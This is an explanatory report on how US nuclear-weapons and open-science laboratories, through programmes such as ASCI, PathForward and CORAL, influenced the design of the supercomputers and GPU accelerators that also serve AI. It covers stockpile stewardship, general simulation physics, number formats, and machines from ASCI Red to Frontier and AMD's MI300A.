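# How nuclear-weapons laboratories and supercomputing programmes shape the chips used for AI

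## What do weapons laboratories compute, and what is an accelerator?

The US Department of Energy owns a group of national laboratories that have for decades bought some of the fastest computers in the world. Three of the laboratories maintain the country's nuclear weapons, and others do open research in sciences such as physics, chemistry and biology. Accelerators now do most of the arithmetic in the laboratories' fastest machines. An accelerator is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that works alongside an ordinary processor (CPU) and does many simple operations in parallel. Developers train and run AI models on closely related chips.

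### Weapons without explosive tests

The United States conducted 1,054 explosive nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the official count in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The last, a Los Alamos test named Divider, took place underground in Nevada on 23 September 1992. Congress passed a temporary moratorium that year, President Clinton continued it in 1993, and later administrations kept to it. The United States replaced testing with stockpile stewardship, the programme that maintains the weapons through experiment and simulation.

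Weapons designers had used calculations since the Manhattan Project, but they always relied on tests for the final answer. According to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), the early codes treated a weapon as symmetrical, in one or two dimensions, because the computers lacked the speed and memory for more. Designers then adjusted each code until it reproduced the results of real tests. A code calibrated this way is reliable for small changes to a tested design but becomes unreliable as the changes grow. This limitation became a serious problem after 1992, when designers could no longer order another test. Weapons change even when nobody redesigns them, because plutonium ages, suppliers stop making a material, and factories switch methods.

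The Department of Energy began the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) in 1995 to close this gap. The programme later became Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC), and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which Congress created in 2000, now runs it. According to the programme's *25 Years of Accomplishments*, its first goal was to increase computing speed roughly 10,000-fold in about ten years, to 100 trillion operations per second. Laboratory staff had calculated that they needed this speed to start moving from two-dimensional to three-dimensional simulation.

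Livermore's Purple machine met the target in 2005, but it took about 15 more years for three-dimensional codes to be used routinely at a resolution good enough for design and assessment, according to *Reflections on Notable Events in High Performance Computing at LLNL Since 1995*, by McCoy, Clouse and Neely.

Laboratories can't certify a weapon by simulation alone. Code teams first run problems that have an exact mathematical solution, such as an idealised spherical blast wave, to check whether the program solves its equations correctly. They then compare its results with a set of experiments, keeping the model's settings fixed throughout so that they can't tune the code to each result. They also estimate how far the remaining uncertainties could shift the answer. The experimental data come partly from old test records, which staff still reanalyse, and partly from new facilities: giant lasers,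 X-ray machines that photograph exploding metal, and "subcritical" experiments in Nevada, which produce no self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had conducted 34 subcritical experiments by May 2024. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command send the President and Congress an assessment of the stockpile.

In August 2024 the then head of NNSA said that the United States had "no technical reasons" to test nuclear weapons. The National Academies are more guarded about the simulation codes, which they say still depend heavily on calibration against data from past underground tests. No simulation can yet resolve every relevant length and time scale. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argued in late 2025 that the United States has an advantage over Russia and China because it has far more test results and much better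 computational tools, and that a return to testing would help Russia and China catch up.

The policy is less settled than it was. President Trump ordered a resumption of nuclear weapons tests in October 2025. In March 2026, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026), a senior State Department official told senators that the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like. An underground blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026 used chemical explosive, and NNSA (2026) said it was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear explosions. The agency's administrator, Brandon Williams (2026), told Congress that NNSA would no longer define itself solely as a stewardship organisation and would focus on weapons production. New and modified warheads move further from the tested designs, which if anything raises the demand for simulation. The Congressional Research Service's *National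 Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) notes that a Senate committee has asked NNSA for briefings on its readiness to test and on its use of AI in weapons design and stewardship.

### What the codes simulate

In published, general terms, the physics falls under a few headings.

Weapons laboratories simulate fluid flow because even solid metal flows under extreme pressure. A code divides the simulated object into a mesh of small cells and calculates, step by step, how mass, momentum and energy pass between neighbouring cells. The mesh can move and deform with the material or stay still while the material flows through it, and weapons codes combine the two approaches. Turbulence is especially demanding to simulate because small eddies affect large ones. A 2018 simulation of two mixing fluids on Livermore's Sierra machine used 98 billion cells. Finer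 meshes require much more computing. Halving the width of every cell in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the work grows sixteenfold.

Weapons laboratories also simulate transport, the movement of radiation and particles such as neutrons through matter. The code has to track direction and energy as well as position, which multiplies the number of unknowns. It uses large tables of measured and calculated data on how readily each material absorbs or scatters the radiation and particles.

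Separate models describe how materials behave, including how much a metal compresses at a given pressure and temperature, when it melts, how strong it is, and whether any of this changes with age. Plutonium decays slowly and leaves small amounts of helium inside the metal. By 2030, several weapons will contain plutonium parts more than 50 years old. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, concluded in 2006 that the research supported long service lives for these parts, and the laboratories have continued to study the question.

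Modest errors matter in these calculations. The simplest textbook theory of detonation often predicts a gas explosion to within 1 or 2 per cent, but experiments found errors of 10 to 15 per cent in some quantities, including pressure. Errors of that size are acceptable in mining, but the National Academies judge them too large for nuclear weapons, where small early deviations can grow into large differences in energy output. The laboratories also simulate more ordinary events, such as a weapon falling, a fuel fire, or a lorry hitting the vehicle that carries the weapon.

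### Two families of laboratories

Los Alamos (founded in 1943) and Livermore (1952) designed the nuclear explosive in every US weapon. Sandia (1949) designs the non-nuclear parts, such as power sources and radiation-hardened electronics, and integrates the warhead with its missile or aircraft. Contractors operate all three laboratories for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), and the laboratories have about 35,600 permanent staff in total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025).

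Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley report to a different part of the Department of Energy, its Office of Science. They do not design weapons, and their computing centres are open to university and industrial researchers. The Congressional Research Service does, however, list all three among the laboratories that do some work for NNSA's weapons programme. The town of Oak Ridge also has a plant, Y-12, that makes uranium parts for warheads, but it is a separate site from the laboratory.

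Joint purchasing ties the families together. In 2014 Oak Ridge, Argonne and Livermore formed a buying partnership called CORAL. A joint purchase lets the laboratories pool their experts and issue one request for bids, and it gives a vendor the prospect of selling more than one machine. In the first round, Livermore bought Sierra for weapons work and Oak Ridge bought Summit for open science. The two machines had similar designs, with IBM CPUs and Nvidia GPUs. The second round produced Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Livermore, both with AMD processors. The weapons and open-science laboratories therefore help choose each other's hardware.

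### Processors, memory and networks

A CPU has a modest number of powerful cores, each good at running a long series of varied instructions. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to many numbers at once. GPUs suit a mesh with billions of cells because much the same formula applies to every cell. The CPU handles the parts of a program that must run in sequence. Sierra has 4,320 nodes (a node is roughly one self-contained computer), each with two CPUs and four GPUs, and the GPUs supply over 90 per cent of its computing power. Programmers had to modify the weapons codes substantially to use the GPUs.

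The usual measure of speed is floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s, where one operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A petaflop is 10^15 of these per second and an exaflop is 10^18. Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* reported that El Capitan, whose chips each combine a CPU and a GPU, is capable of about 2.79 exaflops. Such figures are usually peak speeds, which the chips could reach if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. Real programs run slower, often much slower.

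One reason is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that memory can deliver to the processor. Suppose a program adds two long lists of 64-bit numbers. Each addition reads 16 bytes and writes 8, for a total of 24. If the memory can move 2.4 trillion bytes per second, the chip can do 100 billion additions per second, or a tenth of a teraflop, even if its arithmetic units could do several hundred times more. Makers of accelerators therefore place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. A program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte moved, determines whether memory or arithmetic limits its speed.

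The other common bottleneck is the interconnect, the network that joins the nodes. Each node holds one piece of the mesh, and after each time step it must exchange border values with the nodes holding the neighbouring pieces. If the network is slow, expensive processors sit idle. Training a large AI model across thousands of chips raises the same problem, because the chips must keep combining their updates to the model.

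### Number formats and rounding

Computers store fractional numbers in a binary version of scientific notation, with a sign, some digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the binary point. More bits allow more digits and a wider range of values.

| Format | Bits | Decimal digits (approx.) | Largest value (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, double precision | 64 | 16 | 10^308 |
| FP32, single precision | 32 | 7 | 10^38 |
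| FP16, half precision | 16 | 3 | 65,504 |
| FP8 (one common version) | 8 | 1 | 448 |
| FP4 | 4 | less than 1 | 6 |

FP4 has only 15 distinct values, from −6 to 6, so software attaches a shared scaling factor to each small block of numbers. INT8, another format common in AI, holds whole numbers from −128 to 127.

Rounding is where the difference bites. Start at zero and add 0.001 ten thousand times, storing the total after every addition. The right answer is 10. In FP64 the result is 10 to within a hundred-billionth. In FP16 the total climbs to 4 after about 3,000 additions and then stops for good. Between 4 and 8, neighbouring FP16 numbers lie about 0.004 apart, so 4.001 rounds back to 4, every time. (Between 2 and 4 the error runs the other way. The gap there is about 0.002, each addition rounds up to a full gap, and the total grows almost twice as fast as it should.)

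Rounding errors can build up in a physics code that advances through many thousands of small steps, which is why 64-bit arithmetic (FP64) became the standard for such codes. Neural networks tolerate low precision much better, particularly if the chip multiplies in 16 bits or fewer and keeps the running total in 32.

Low precision also reduces memory traffic and circuit area. A 16-bit number needs a quarter of the memory traffic of a 64-bit one, and the area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. FP64 carries 53 significant binary digits and FP16 carries 11, so the core of an FP64 multiplier takes something like 23 times the area. A speed in FLOP/s therefore means little without its number format, because an exaflop in FP64 takes much more hardware than an exaflop in FP4.

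### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To get one entry of the product of two matrices, you multiply each number in a row of the first by the matching number in a column of the second, then add up the results. If the row is (1, 2) and the column is (5, 7), the entry is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions for each of the n² entries in the result, so the ordinary method needs n²(2n − 1) operations, or about 2n³. When n is 10,000, that is about two trillion operations, while the two matrices and their product together hold only 300 million numbers. Doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by eight and the data by four. Large matrix products therefore involve a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip fetches, so they can keep its arithmetic units busy, which adding two lists cannot do.

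Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplication. A typical layer multiplies a table of inputs by a table of learned weights. Chip makers have therefore added units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, that multiply small matrices in one step. Some scientific simulations also spend much of their time multiplying matrices, but others hardly do so.

### Dual use

In export law, a dual-use item has both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the US rules for such items. Whether a sale needs a licence can depend on the item's technical properties, its destination, the buyer and the intended use.

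Accelerators fit the definition unusually well because the same chip can run a weapons code and train a language model without modification. How much the weapons and science laboratories shaped that chip is a question of history and engineering. Governments face the harder question of whether they can restrict one use of the hardware without restricting the other, when AI companies have far more influence over chip design than any laboratory.

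## Why did weapons simulation move to commercial chips?

For about four decades, the weapons laboratories ran their codes on computers that manufacturers had designed largely for scientific customers. In the mid-1990s the laboratories switched, mostly because of cost, to machines assembled from thousands of commercial processors. They made later changes mostly to limit electricity use, and by 2012 the fastest computer in any Department of Energy laboratory got most of its speed from graphics chips.

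### First customers

Wartime Los Alamos started with mechanical desk calculators and also used IBM punched-card machines. Scientists' wives, members of the Women's Army Corps and local civilians operated the calculators, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate ballistic tables, but its first job was a calculation for Edward Teller's hydrogen bomb design, according to the historian Robert Seidel. Los Alamos had its own computer, the MANIAC, by 1952. Livermore opened that year and had already ordered a Univac-1, according to *60 Years of Computing at Lawrence Livermore National Lab* (2015).

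By the 1960s, specialist firms were building machines for customers such as the weapons laboratories. Control Data introduced the CDC 6600, which could do about three million operations per second, in 1964. Livermore and Los Alamos were among the first buyers. *Purchasing Power* (Cameron, 2017) describes a contentious choice of machine at Los Alamos in the mid-1960s, in which computing experts and users disagreed about what the laboratory's computing should be. The 6600's designer, Seymour Cray, later founded Cray Research, which sent the first Cray-1 to Los Alamos in 1976. The Cray-1 was a vector machine, meaning that one instruction applied the same operation to a whole list of numbers. GPUs work in a similar way.

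The laboratories influenced these machines through their software as well as their orders. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says some of its early work affected vendors' systems, including timesharing and "checkpoint restart", which saves the state of a long calculation so that it can resume after a failure. Manufacturers designed for the government because it was their best-paying customer, and the laboratories depended on the manufacturers in turn. Livermore's *50 Years of Computation* (2002) reports that the laboratory relied on a single vendor for the speed it needed, up to and including the Crays.

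### Why the specialists could no longer supply the speed

The supercomputer market collapsed just as nuclear testing ended. The government bought fewer large computers after the Cold War, and other customers turned to PCs and workstations. Of the 15 leading computer companies of 1975, only four survived into the early 2000s, according to the Advanced Simulation & Computing Program. Nine companies attended an ASCI planning workshop in September 1994, and within a year four of them had gone bankrupt or left the supercomputer business. Silicon Graphics bought the struggling Cray Research in 1996. The laboratories were shrinking too. McCoy and colleagues recall that Livermore's computing centre went from 225 staff in 1989 to 132 in 1992. They also recall that ASCI's first executive there once showed managers a slide placing the laboratory's computing power slightly below Finland's.

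Meanwhile the laboratories needed much faster computers. In 1994 two Livermore scientists, Randy Christensen and Charlie McMillan, estimated how fast. An important two-dimensional weapons calculation took 500 hours on a Cray Y-MP, which they rated at 333 million operations per second. Running it in three dimensions would multiply the work by about 1,000, and replacing factors fitted to old tests with better physics would multiply it by another 100, giving 50 million hours. To finish in 100 hours, a new machine would have to equal 500,000 Crays, or about 167 teraflops (a teraflop is 10^12 operations per second). ASCI allowed for more efficient programs and set the goal at 100 teraflops. The estimate was more a planning target than a measurement, since the two multipliers are round numbers and Christensen and McMillan expected later research to push the figure both up and down.

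ASCI had a deadline because scientists who had worked on nuclear tests would begin to retire around 2005, and it wanted them to check the new codes before they left. If chip performance kept doubling every 18 months, computers would be about 100 times faster after ten years. The goal was more than 7,000 times the speed of Livermore's best machine. Most of the difference had to come from using many more processors at once.

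In a 1989 talk called "Attack of the Killer Micros", Eugene Brooks of Livermore argued that the cheap microprocessors in small computers would overtake specialist processors. They were slower, but they improved faster because sales of small computers paid for their development. *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories* distinguishes mainstream supercomputers, in which designers gradually added parallel parts to a sequential machine, from radical designs that were far more parallel. ASCI broke with the past by backing the radical designs.

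Gil Weigand, who ran the ASCI programme, announced at a hotel outside Santa Fe on 5 January 1995 that its first machine would be massively parallel and would go to Sandia. The computing directors of Los Alamos and Livermore had each expected their own lab to get it. Staff at the two labs accepted that Sandia's design would work but doubted that enough other customers would buy it, so they proposed linking multiprocessor servers that a company could also sell to businesses. ASCI paid for both approaches.

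ASCI contributed scale and money more than the idea of using commercial chips. In 1994, NASA researchers linked 16 PC processors into a working cluster. Cray's 1995 T3E also used large numbers of commodity processors (Route Fifty, *Army is first customer for brand-new Cray X1*, 2003).

### What the PathForward contracts paid for

The processors were easy to buy, but nobody sold a network that could keep ten thousand of them busy. In July 1997 the laboratories invited 21 companies to propose one. President Clinton announced the resulting contracts, called PathForward, in February 1998. The Department of Energy's *'PathForward' Aims for 30 Trillion Operations Per Second By 2001* (1998) names the winners as Digital Equipment, IBM, Sun Microsystems and Silicon Graphics/Cray, which would share $50 million over four years. (The department reused the name in 2016 for a programme of exascale research.)

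The terms left most of the control with the companies. According to the Department of Energy's *Statement of Considerations*, a legal paper on patent rights, a company that paid at least 20 per cent of the cost could keep the patents on its inventions, while the government kept a free licence for its own use. The company also had to make the resulting products substantially in the United States unless it could show that this was not commercially feasible. The laboratories specified how fast the network should be and left the design to the companies, "in order to avoid directing industry". They expected demonstrations and reports rather than hardware, and planned to buy the finished products later like any other customer.

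The technology also had to be in the company's business plan already. The government was paying for it to arrive sooner and at a larger scale. The effect of the money is hard to measure because nobody can know when the companies would have delivered without it. In one modest early result, Compaq, which had bought Digital, built a test machine of 128 servers that reached 154 billion operations per second, according to a news report reposted by Linux Today. Early PathForward money also paid for improvements to the Quadrics network, and later contracts helped to develop Lustre, a file system that lets thousands of processors read and write the same files. Computer centres outside the weapons programme adopted both. But in 2001 the fastest ASCI machine had a peak speed of 12.3 teraflops, well short of the announced goal of 30.

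### Desktop chips and business servers

The table gives the speed of the main machines on Linpack, a standard test that solves a large set of linear equations. Linpack consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so a machine usually scores much higher on it than on a typical physics code.

| Machine | Laboratory and year | Main processors | Linpack speed (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia, 1997 | 9,216 Intel Pentium Pro | 1.3 |
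| ASCI White | Livermore, 2001 | 8,192 IBM Power3 | 7.2 |
| Blue Gene/L | Livermore, 2005 | 131,072 IBM PowerPC 440 | 281 |
| Roadrunner | Los Alamos, 2008 | about 13,000 IBM Cell chips, 6,500 AMD Opterons | 1,026 |
| Titan | Oak Ridge, 2012 | 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, as many AMD Opterons | 17,590 |

ASCI Red used the most powerful processor Intel then sold for desktop computers. Intel designed a new network to join the processors, and Sandia supplied a stripped-down operating system. ASCI had no budget of its own yet, so the department started the purchase with $15 million from a technology-transfer fund, on the condition that the project would help both the weapons programme and US industry. Sceptics thought a machine with so many parts would keep breaking down or prove impossible to program. ASCI Red passed one teraflop in December 1996, years earlier than many computer scientists had expected,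 and ran until 2006.

Intel still left the supercomputer business within about a year, because its machines competed with those of companies that bought its processors. Cray continued the design, and in 2004 Sandia ordered a similar machine, Red Storm, this time with AMD processors. Cray turned Red Storm into a product line, and one of its descendants, Oak Ridge's Jaguar, became the world's fastest computer in 2009.

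ASCI White took the other approach. It cost $110 million, according to Nextgov's *Supercomputer souped up* (2000), and was a very large version of the RS/6000 SP, a system IBM already sold. Each of its 512 nodes held 16 processors that shared one memory. TOP500, which ranks the world's fastest computers, notes in *No. 1 system from November 2000 to November 2001* that this layout was becoming more common. White's first Linpack result was only 4.9 teraflops, or 40 per cent of its peak. Still, weapons scientists could use it at once. Livermore had run the first three-dimensional simulation of one stage of a weapon on an earlier IBM machine, Blue Pacific, and the run took 492 hours on 1,000 processors. Staff completed a simulation of the other stage on White in spring 2001.

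### Blue Gene/L and the electricity problem

Some supercomputers with specialised processors still outperformed those built from commercial parts. In 2002 the Japanese company NEC completed the Earth Simulator, a vector machine with a peak of 40 teraflops, which was faster than any computer in the United States. It reportedly cost $350 million and drew 10 megawatts. The US government had also kept the specialised option open by subsidising four years of work on a new Cray vector computer.

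Livermore found a cheaper design partly by chance. In 2000 two of its staff went to an IBM research centre to look at networks, heard about a computer that IBM was designing for a single problem in particle physics, and decided they wanted the whole machine. The design used very large numbers of slow, low-power processors, the opposite of the Earth Simulator's approach. The power a chip uses in switching rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, and a slower chip can run at a lower voltage. In the ideal case, halving the clock speed also halves the voltage and cuts this power to an eighth, so two slow chips do the work of one fast chip using a quarter of the electricity.

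IBM put two PowerPC 440 processors, a type made for embedded devices, on each Blue Gene chip along with the network connections. Each chip had a peak of 5.6 billion operations per second, so 65,536 of them had a combined peak of about 367 teraflops. The designers aimed to keep the whole machine under one megawatt. Livermore bought it in a single $290 million contract with Purple, the more conventional machine that met ASCI's original target. The drawback of Blue Gene was that a program had to divide into tens of thousands of equal pieces, and Livermore at first wanted it only for calculations that could be divided that way.

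IBM also sold smaller versions to universities and companies, which spread the cost of development. The line lasted three generations. Livermore's last machine in the line, Sequoia, had about 1.6 million processor cores, and the laboratory retired it in 2020. By then the industry had settled on another way to save power.

### Roadrunner and Titan

Los Alamos took that other approach first. Its Roadrunner supercomputer cost $121 million (Bryan, 2013, *End of the line for Roadrunner supercomputer*), and in 2008 it became the first computer to sustain a petaflop on Linpack. It paired each core of its ordinary AMD processors with an accelerator, the PowerXCell 8i, a version of the Sony PlayStation 3's chip that IBM had modified to do fast double-precision arithmetic. GPUs were not ready for the job when Los Alamos chose this chip, because Nvidia's first GPU with double precision appeared only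 in 2008. Roadrunner used less than a third as much power per petaflop as Jaguar, which had no accelerators.

The drawback was that Cell chips were hard to program. Eight small cores on each chip did most of the arithmetic, and each core had only 256 kilobytes of its own memory to work from. Programmers had to break up their codes and write explicit instructions to move every piece of data in and out of that memory. Some teams got excellent results, including a simulation of laser light with 400 billion particles, but much of their programming work was specific to the Cell.

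Los Alamos switched Roadrunner off on 31 March 2013, when it was still the 22nd fastest computer in the world, according to TOP500's *With Roadrunner's Retirement, Petascale Enters Middle Age* (2013). Dice's *World's First Petaflop Supercomputer Roadrunner Retired* (2013) reports that the laboratory said future machines would have to improve on Roadrunner's efficiency "to make the power bill affordable". An efficiency figure from EPFL implies that Roadrunner drew about 2.3 megawatts. By 2013 the machine one place below it in the ranking matched its speed on 0.49 megawatts, according to a news report reposted by MacSurfer. IBM never released a more powerful successor to Roadrunner's PowerXCell 8i chip, and Sony chose an AMD processor for the PlayStation 4. Like Roadrunner, most of the laboratories' later flagship machines pair CPUs with accelerators.

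Oak Ridge adopted the pairing when it upgraded Jaguar into Titan in 2012. Power is the clearest reason. Titan was ten times as fast as Jaguar on Linpack, but it fitted into the same cabinets and drew about 8 megawatts, against Jaguar's 7. Adding more of Jaguar's CPUs could not have come close to that speed within the same power and space. By then Nvidia's GPUs also had three things that Roadrunner's generation had lacked, which were fast double precision, memory that corrects its own errors, and CUDA, a programming system that thousands of developers already used. Nvidia sold GPUs to a large and growing market and did not depend on one games console, so Oak Ridge could expect a successor to the chip.

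### The bargain

The laboratories got their computing speed cheaply. ASCI spent over $5.2 billion in its first decade, but only about 15 per cent of that, roughly $780 million, went on computers. All of them together cost a little over twice the reported cost of the Earth Simulator alone.

The laboratories gave up much of their say over chip design. In 1996 ASCI asked bidders for its second round of machines to supply one to three bytes of memory bandwidth for every operation. Five years later it was still asking for at least one. Each of Titan's GPUs supplied about 0.19, so a program had to do roughly five double-precision operations on every byte it fetched to keep the chip busy, and many physics codes do far fewer. Oak Ridge's order of 18,688 GPUs for Titan was large for a laboratory, but Nvidia sold more than a thousand times as many to gamers, who had almost no use for double precision.

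## How do the laboratories steer the design of a commercial chip?

Chip companies settle the main features of an accelerator years before anyone can buy it. A laboratory that waits until it needs a new computer can only choose from what the companies have already designed, usually for somebody else. So the US laboratories pay the companies for research long before they order a computer, and later invite the same companies to compete for the order. They did this most thoroughly in the exascale programme, which began in 2011 and produced the supercomputers Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and El Capitan at Livermore.

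### Five rounds of research contracts

In a 2008 study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, specialists thought the United States could not build an exaflop computer by 2015 unless the technology changed course, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL). The two main obstacles were electricity use and the unreliability of machines with so many parts. Even at the efficiency that the Titan supercomputer reached in 2012, an exaflop computer would need about 450 megawatts.

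The Department of Energy began in 2011 with a request for information, which sets out what the government wants and asks companies what they could build and what research they would need to do first, without offering to buy anything. *A Research Retrospective on the AMD Exascale Computing Journey* (Loh, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes the targets from the perspective of AMD, one of the companies that responded. The department wanted 1,000 petaflops on Linpack by 2019 or 2020, with a 20-megawatt limit that covered only the computing parts. It also wanted 300 petaflops on other, less regular programs, so a machine that was good only at Linpack would not meet the targets. The department doubted that the commercial market would produce all this in time without help.

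Companies then competed for money by responding to requests for proposals. Laboratory specialists reviewed the bids, and an executive team chose among them. The department went through this process five times, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *"Forward" Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence*.

| Round | Year | Government money ($ million) | Companies | Main subject |
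|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastForward 1 | 2012 | 62.5 | AMD, IBM, Intel, Nvidia, Whamcloud | Processors, memory, storage |
| DesignForward 1 | 2013 | 25.4 | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, Nvidia | Networks |
| FastForward 2 | 2014 | 99.2 | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, Nvidia | Nodes and memory |
| DesignForward 2 | 2015 | 10 | AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel | Whole systems |
| PathForward | 2017 | over 260 | AMD, Cray, HPE, IBM, Intel, Nvidia | Turning designs into products |
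| Total | | over 457 | | |

The companies put more than $170 million of their own money into PathForward, which brings the known total to over $627 million. They also had to pay at least 40 per cent of the cost in the earlier rounds. If the first four sums in the table are the government's share only, the companies spent at least another $130 million on those rounds. These are modest sums for chip design, since the government's share averaged under $60 million a year over eight years, split between four to six companies. AMD's share of FastForward 2 was $32 million, according to a company press release that Loh and colleagues cite.

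In return for their 40 per cent share, the companies kept the intellectual property. In 1998, they had needed to contribute only 20 per cent to keep it. Owning a design lets a company sell it to other customers, which the department wants. Hal Finkel, who directs computing research there, told the Exascale Computing Project that the department looks for technologies that are "first of a kind but not one of a kind". A chip with many buyers costs each of them less and is more likely to have a successor, as Los Alamos learned from Roadrunner. But the department also wanted to avoid paying for work that would mostly benefit other markets. These aims conflict because the more customers want a feature, the more likely the company would have built it anyway.

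### Proxy applications and simulated chips

For each contract, technical representatives from the laboratories helped to negotiate the terms, checked the company's progress and told its engineers what scientific codes needed. PathForward's six contracts had 267 milestones, and reviewers from six laboratories judged the results, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *Non-Proprietary Companion to the Q1 CY2021 PathForward Final Assessment*. The companies had met all the milestones by October 2021.

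Some of the laboratories' real codes are classified and many run to millions of lines, so the laboratories gave the engineers proxy applications. These are small programs that each imitate one demanding part of a large code, such as the way it fetches data from memory or passes messages between nodes. An engineer can run a proxy application on a simulator, a program that imitates a chip nobody has built yet. The engineer then changes the simulated design, for example by adding memory bandwidth, and runs the proxy application again to see how much time the change saves. Laboratory staff also ran their own workloads on Intel's simulators at joint programming sessions.

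Detailed simulators are far too slow to model a whole supercomputer, so AMD simulated short pieces of code in detail, measured how similar code ran on existing hardware, and combined the results in a simpler mathematical model of the full machine. Loh and colleagues admit the tools often fitted together badly. They preferred getting a rough answer quickly to getting a precise one months later, because the assumptions would have changed by then.

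Working with the laboratories also helped persuade AMD to drop an idea. Its first exascale design had a fast memory beside the processor and a larger, slower one outside the package that would keep its contents without power. AMD asked the department's programmers to identify the data their codes used most, so that it could keep those data in the fast memory. This was often a poor choice, because the processor already held the most heavily used data in its cache, a small store on the chip itself, and seldom had to fetch them from either memory. Department specialists also warned that restructuring their codes around two memories would be hard. AMD left the slower memory out of its next design, partly for these reasons and partly because it had begun to doubt that such memory would be commercially viable in time.

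Nearly all the evidence on whether the contracts changed what the companies built comes from people who gave or received the money. Matthew Bolitho of Nvidia told the Exascale Computing Project that PathForward gave his team a mandate to work immediately on technologies it had been planning for later. Scott Pakin of Los Alamos said that large companies explored ideas earlier than they had intended, while smaller ones tried some they might otherwise never have tried. This suggests that the money mainly sped up work the companies already planned to do. Al Geist, who wrote many of the purchasing documents, told ORNL that exascale turned out to need "very incremental steps" and none of the exotic technology that people expected in 2008. AMD's experience fits that view, since its research on optical links and on memory chips that do arithmetic did not reach the first exascale machines.

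### From research to an order

The laboratories buy the computers through a separate competition, run by their joint buying partnership, CORAL. They held a second round, CORAL-2, for exascale computers. The official notice, republished in SAM Daily (2018), announces a single request for proposals for both the computers and the "associated Non-Recurring Engineering (NRE) support".

NRE money pays for engineering that a machine on order needs and that the company would not otherwise do, or would not do in time. On El Capitan, some of it paid for the software that passes messages between nodes. Bronis de Supinski of Livermore distinguishes NRE from PathForward money by how close the work is to a finished machine, because a research contract can fund an idea that never reaches any product.

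The budget was up to $1.8 billion for two or possibly three machines at $400–600 million each, according to Data Center Dynamics' *US plans to spend up to $1.8bn on two new exascale supercomputers*. Summit had cost $205 million. The Next Platform's *Bidders Off And Running After $1.8 Billion DOE Exascale Super Deals* sets out what the laboratories asked for:

- a peak of at least 1.3 exaflops in double precision, because they did not expect a flat exaflop to be enough for their applications
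- at least 8 petabytes of memory, of which 5 had to be high-bandwidth memory, a figure based on tests with simulated exascale applications
- 20 to 30 megawatts if possible, and 40 at most.

The Next Platform also reports that real applications were supposed to run 50 times as fast as on Summit and Sierra. The intended comparison was probably with Titan's generation, since 1.3 exaflops is 48 times Titan's peak but only about six times Summit's.

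The laboratories had paid all six PathForward companies to prepare for this competition, and some of them lost. AMD and Intel supplied the processors for the three exascale machines, and Cray, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought in 2019, supplied the network. IBM and Nvidia supplied neither. Funding the losers still helped the laboratories, because a company that expects serious rivals has to offer a better machine for the price.

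Prototypes follow the order and let programmers start on early versions of the hardware. The last step is the acceptance test, in which the laboratory runs agreed programs on the installed machine before taking it over. The choice of programs affects which improvements count. AMD had researched ways to run many interdependent tasks without making them all wait for one another, and got impressive gains on single nodes. But those gains did not count in the acceptance test, because the official versions of the benchmarks did not use these features.

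### AMD's MI300A

AMD took twelve years to get from the first research contract to El Capitan. In 2011 the company was already selling a PC chip that combined a CPU and a GPU, and it proposed a much larger version as the basis of an exascale computer. Its 2012 concept was a single package with eight CPU cores, GPU units capable of 12 teraflops, and 128 gigabytes of stacked memory. Reaching an exaflop would take 83,334 of these packages at full efficiency and over 100,000 in practice, so the 20-megawatt limit left at most 200 watts for each node.

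AMD revised the concept three times. The 2014 version put the memory directly on top of the GPU, in stacks 16 layers high. Memory makers were not going to reach that height in time, and the layers would have trapped the GPU's heat. The 2016 version went back to eight layers but added an active layer of silicon under the GPU, which made it too complicated to manufacture on schedule. In 2018 AMD laid the parts out more conventionally and reused a connecting chip from its ordinary servers. According to *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision* (Smith, Loh and colleagues, 2024), this did not work well either, because the two halves of the GPU were too far apart and the CPU had a slow route to the memory.

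For Frontier, which the department ordered from Cray in May 2019, AMD went back to putting the CPU and accelerators in separate packages. Each node has one CPU and four MI250X accelerators, connected by fast links. A program can address all of a node's memory as one space, but much of the data still has to travel between packages.

Frontier passed an exaflop in 2022, at least two years after the department's original target date. It drew 21.1 megawatts for 1.1 exaflops, or 19.2 megawatts per exaflop, which just met the power target. The Exascale Computing Project gives a much lower figure of 14.5. It does not explain the calculation, but it probably divided by Frontier's theoretical peak speed instead of its measured speed.

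By then the weapons laboratories had committed themselves to the combined chip, which was a gamble in 2019 because it was still only a product plan. AMD's share of the data-centre GPU market "rounded to zero", according to Sandia News' *Stewardship beats spectatorship*. The company's GPU compiler was brand new, and nobody had ever built a production supercomputer from combined chips.

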